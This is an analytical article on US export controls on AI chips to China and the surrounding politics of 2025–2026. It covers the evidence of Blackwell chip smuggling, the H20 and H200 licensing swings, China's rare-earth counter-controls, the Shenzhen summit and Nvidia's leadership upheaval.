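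The match identifies the chips that produced the starting numbers. UnemploymentLabs wrote that the match "supports, without proving" the claim that Blackwell chips were also used for the training (The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026)). DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the result but doesn't name them. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

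Other reports support the claim but don't settle it. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips believed to be in Inner Mongolia, which would point to smuggling. The official would not say how DeepSeek got them. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had put the number of chips at several thousand.

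If DePue is right, the Chinese industry is divided. The latest models he examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun showed traces of only Hopper chips.

### Leaks, delays and substitutes

The controls may be working even though some barred chips get through. The Blackwell traces fit this reading well, because companies with some of the world's most efficient training methods apparently still went to the trouble and expense of finding barred chips. They probably wouldn't have done so if the chips made little difference.

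*Great Power Antinomies*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Phenomenal World, treats DeepSeek's success as a dilemma for this view. Either the ban worked and DeepSeek showed that it didn't need American chips, or DeepSeek got the chips and the ban failed. But a control can fail to stop a company and still slow it down or raise its costs. The relevant comparison is with what DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as it wanted, and Liang's complaint suggests that it would have built more.

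Others think it is too early to judge. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of 2024 on Hopper chips that the United States still let Nvidia export. China's stockpile of foreign memory was due to last into 2026, and BIS did not restrict chip rentals until that November. Supporters of the controls could make this argument indefinitely, so it needs a date for testing it. By February 2027 the stockpile should be gone and the grace period for existing rentals will be over, so models that Chinese companies release in late 2027 would be a reasonable test. If those models are still only about four months behind, it will be hard to argue that the controls need more time.

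The opposite worry is that the controls speed up Chinese substitutes. Jensen Huang argued in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad" (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*), though he was also trying to regain a market he valued at $50 billion. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, makes the more careful point that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production.

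Chinese chips have so far replaced American ones for only some work. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training. Exceptions include Zhipu, which trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, and DeepSeek, which plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh. Other large companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

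The controls probably gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. Lifting them would not necessarily take those customers away, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. For now the evidence best supports the view that the controls work, although some chips still get through. Chinese developers are short of chips, pay far more for them and release models some months later than the leaders.

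### Offering the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration has also used chip sales as a bargaining tool. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after Huang lobbied the president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

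According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Opium imports, which China had to accept after losing wars to Britain, are still resented there. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, objected to resuming H20 shipments because he thought the chip was far better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He wanted rules that would keep American exports only slightly ahead of Chinese chips (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*).

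In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead. Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered requiring buyers to show they were also investing in Chinese chips.

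Few of the H200s reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the US licensing figures in November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). CNA's account of the Chinese side relies on press reports and unnamed sources.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Commerce Department licensed, same period | 879,000 |
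| Beijing might approve in total, as reported in July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 each |

The licensed chips, which include some of AMD's MI325X, had at least as much computing power as Epoch expects from Huawei's 2026 output. The H200s in Hong Kong alone equaled about two thirds of that output, and they stayed there while Chinese companies paid triple prices on the gray market.

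Reuters' figure for the Hong Kong stock may be too high. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter equals about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia had sold very few before then, so either it had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales or Reuters' two sources overstated the stock.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The November rule then required American licenses for Chinese companies' large-scale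 use of foreign data centers as well.

Beijing also discouraged purchases of foreign chips through rules on data centers. On November 5, 2025, six days after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce, China issued guidance requiring new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In December it required chipmakers that add capacity to use at least 50 percent Chinese equipment (The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026)). Officials reportedly wanted companies to save their H200s for training and to run finished models on Chinese processors.

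On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and expected no further sales. She gave no reason (The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Huang had resigned the week before over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. The company created a board committee on national security the day he resigned. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, pointed out that China had already refused most deliveries (The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

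The H200 permission brought Washington at most about $600 million in duty on that quarter's sales, if the 25 percent applied to the full price. It is hard to identify anything Beijing gave in return. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government decided whether they could have them and preferred a shortage to dependence on the United States. A president gains little by lifting a restriction on chips if the other government then imposes its own. In the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission had leverage because foreign governments were queuing for its fuel.

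### The counter-chokepoint

China has a chokepoint of its own in the minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radar, and about 80 percent of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2024 it had 91 percent of the capacity to refine rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). As with uranium, the ore is much more widespread than the plants that process it. China has less control over antimony, of which it mines 36 percent.

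Beijing began restricting gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. In April 2025 it put seven rare earths under export control in response to Trump's tariffs. American car suppliers ran short within weeks, and analysts think this helped persuade Trump to negotiate (NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026)).

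On October 9, 2025, China went further, adding five more rare earths to its export controls and extra scrutiny for semiconductors. It also announced rules for foreign producers that use Chinese materials, similar to the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, where Trump agreed to reduce tariffs and China agreed to keep exporting rare earths. As part of the same truce, BIS suspended its rule on majority-owned companies, which is the clearest case of China's leverage over minerals restraining American export controls.

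China gave up little control over mineral exports in the truce. It suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony but kept the licensing requirement, so officials could still delay or refuse a shipment (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025). Sales to American military users remained illegal. The export controls it placed on seven rare earths in April 2025 are still in force.

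Beijing has also kept adding export controls. In August 2026 it tightened reviews of drone parts bound for the United States (Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026)). In October it began requiring companies to register before exporting technology in 40 fields, 23 of them in AI (The National Law Review's *China's Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026)). Chinese officials could eventually ration access to China's new AI models, as the United States does with chips.

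### Shenzhen

The minerals did not stop BIS from releasing its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*), and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

The November 19 summit was friendly but produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), said both governments may have preferred easier subjects such as farm trade. According to NDTV, Trump sat beside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new restrictions.

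Five days later, China extended its suspension of the minerals export ban, but only until January 27, 2027, shortly after the wider truce expires on January 10. Each government is now holding back trade measures for only a few weeks at a time. Beijing had reasons for restraint, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who told Bloomberg that it sees Trump as its best option in a divided administration and that new curbs on rare earths would destroy the truce. The day after the extension, Washington announced a plan for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

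To trade a chip control for a lasting concession, a president has to convince the other side that the control will stay lifted. Trump's departments wrote new restrictions days before he arrived in Shenzhen, and Nvidia had just stopped selling the chips he had allowed. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, want stricter controls from January. Xi therefore had little reason to concede much in return for a promise about chips.

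### Who pays for the refusals

The April 2025 ban on the H20 cost Nvidia $2.5 billion in sales that quarter, on top of the $4.5 billion charge, and the company expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter (NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*). These losses gave Nvidia a strong motive to get the ban reversed, and it succeeded within three months.

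By November 2026 the same kind of restriction seemed to cost Nvidia much less. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut its data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, or about 10 to 13 percent of the company's total sales at their current pace. Kress said the rule would not affect revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. She had an interest in calming investors, but her reasoning is sound as long as chips are scarce. If supply exceeded demand, each chip withheld from a Chinese buyer would be a lost sale, and Nvidia would have a reason to start lobbying again.

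A president can repeatedly deny China chips at little cost to the sellers while demand exceeds supply. Denying it chipmaking equipment may hurt the seller more, since ASML still sells a third of its lithography machines to China, and the Dutch government would have to share the cost.

### What buyers learn from the swings

Companies that build data centers have to plan several years ahead, but Washington has changed its chip rules at much shorter intervals. The Chatham House comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, can't plan around it. It expects more countries to invest in their own AI infrastructure as a result. European utilities responded similarly to American enrichment policy in the 1970s, when they could turn to Urenco and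 Eurodif.

Buyers of AI chips don't yet have an equivalent alternative to Nvidia. Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so Malaysian or Brazilian operators who distrust Washington will mostly still buy from Nvidia and apply for a US license. Distrust matters more for Chinese companies, whose government already wants them to switch to domestic chips. Ten of them had American permission to buy Nvidia's H200s, but within a year the Chinese government had held up most of the chips and Nvidia had stopped sending more.

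Events at Nvidia gave buyers another reason for caution. On November 17 its board chair said the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board reinstated him, after hearing from senior levels of the US government that his return posed no national security risk (Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). Trump and Vice President JD Vance had intervened, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models (Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*). The White House was helping to restore the new chip rule's best-known opponent in the same week as the rule, so a buyer trying to guess next year's policy could have found evidence both that the rule would last and that it would not.
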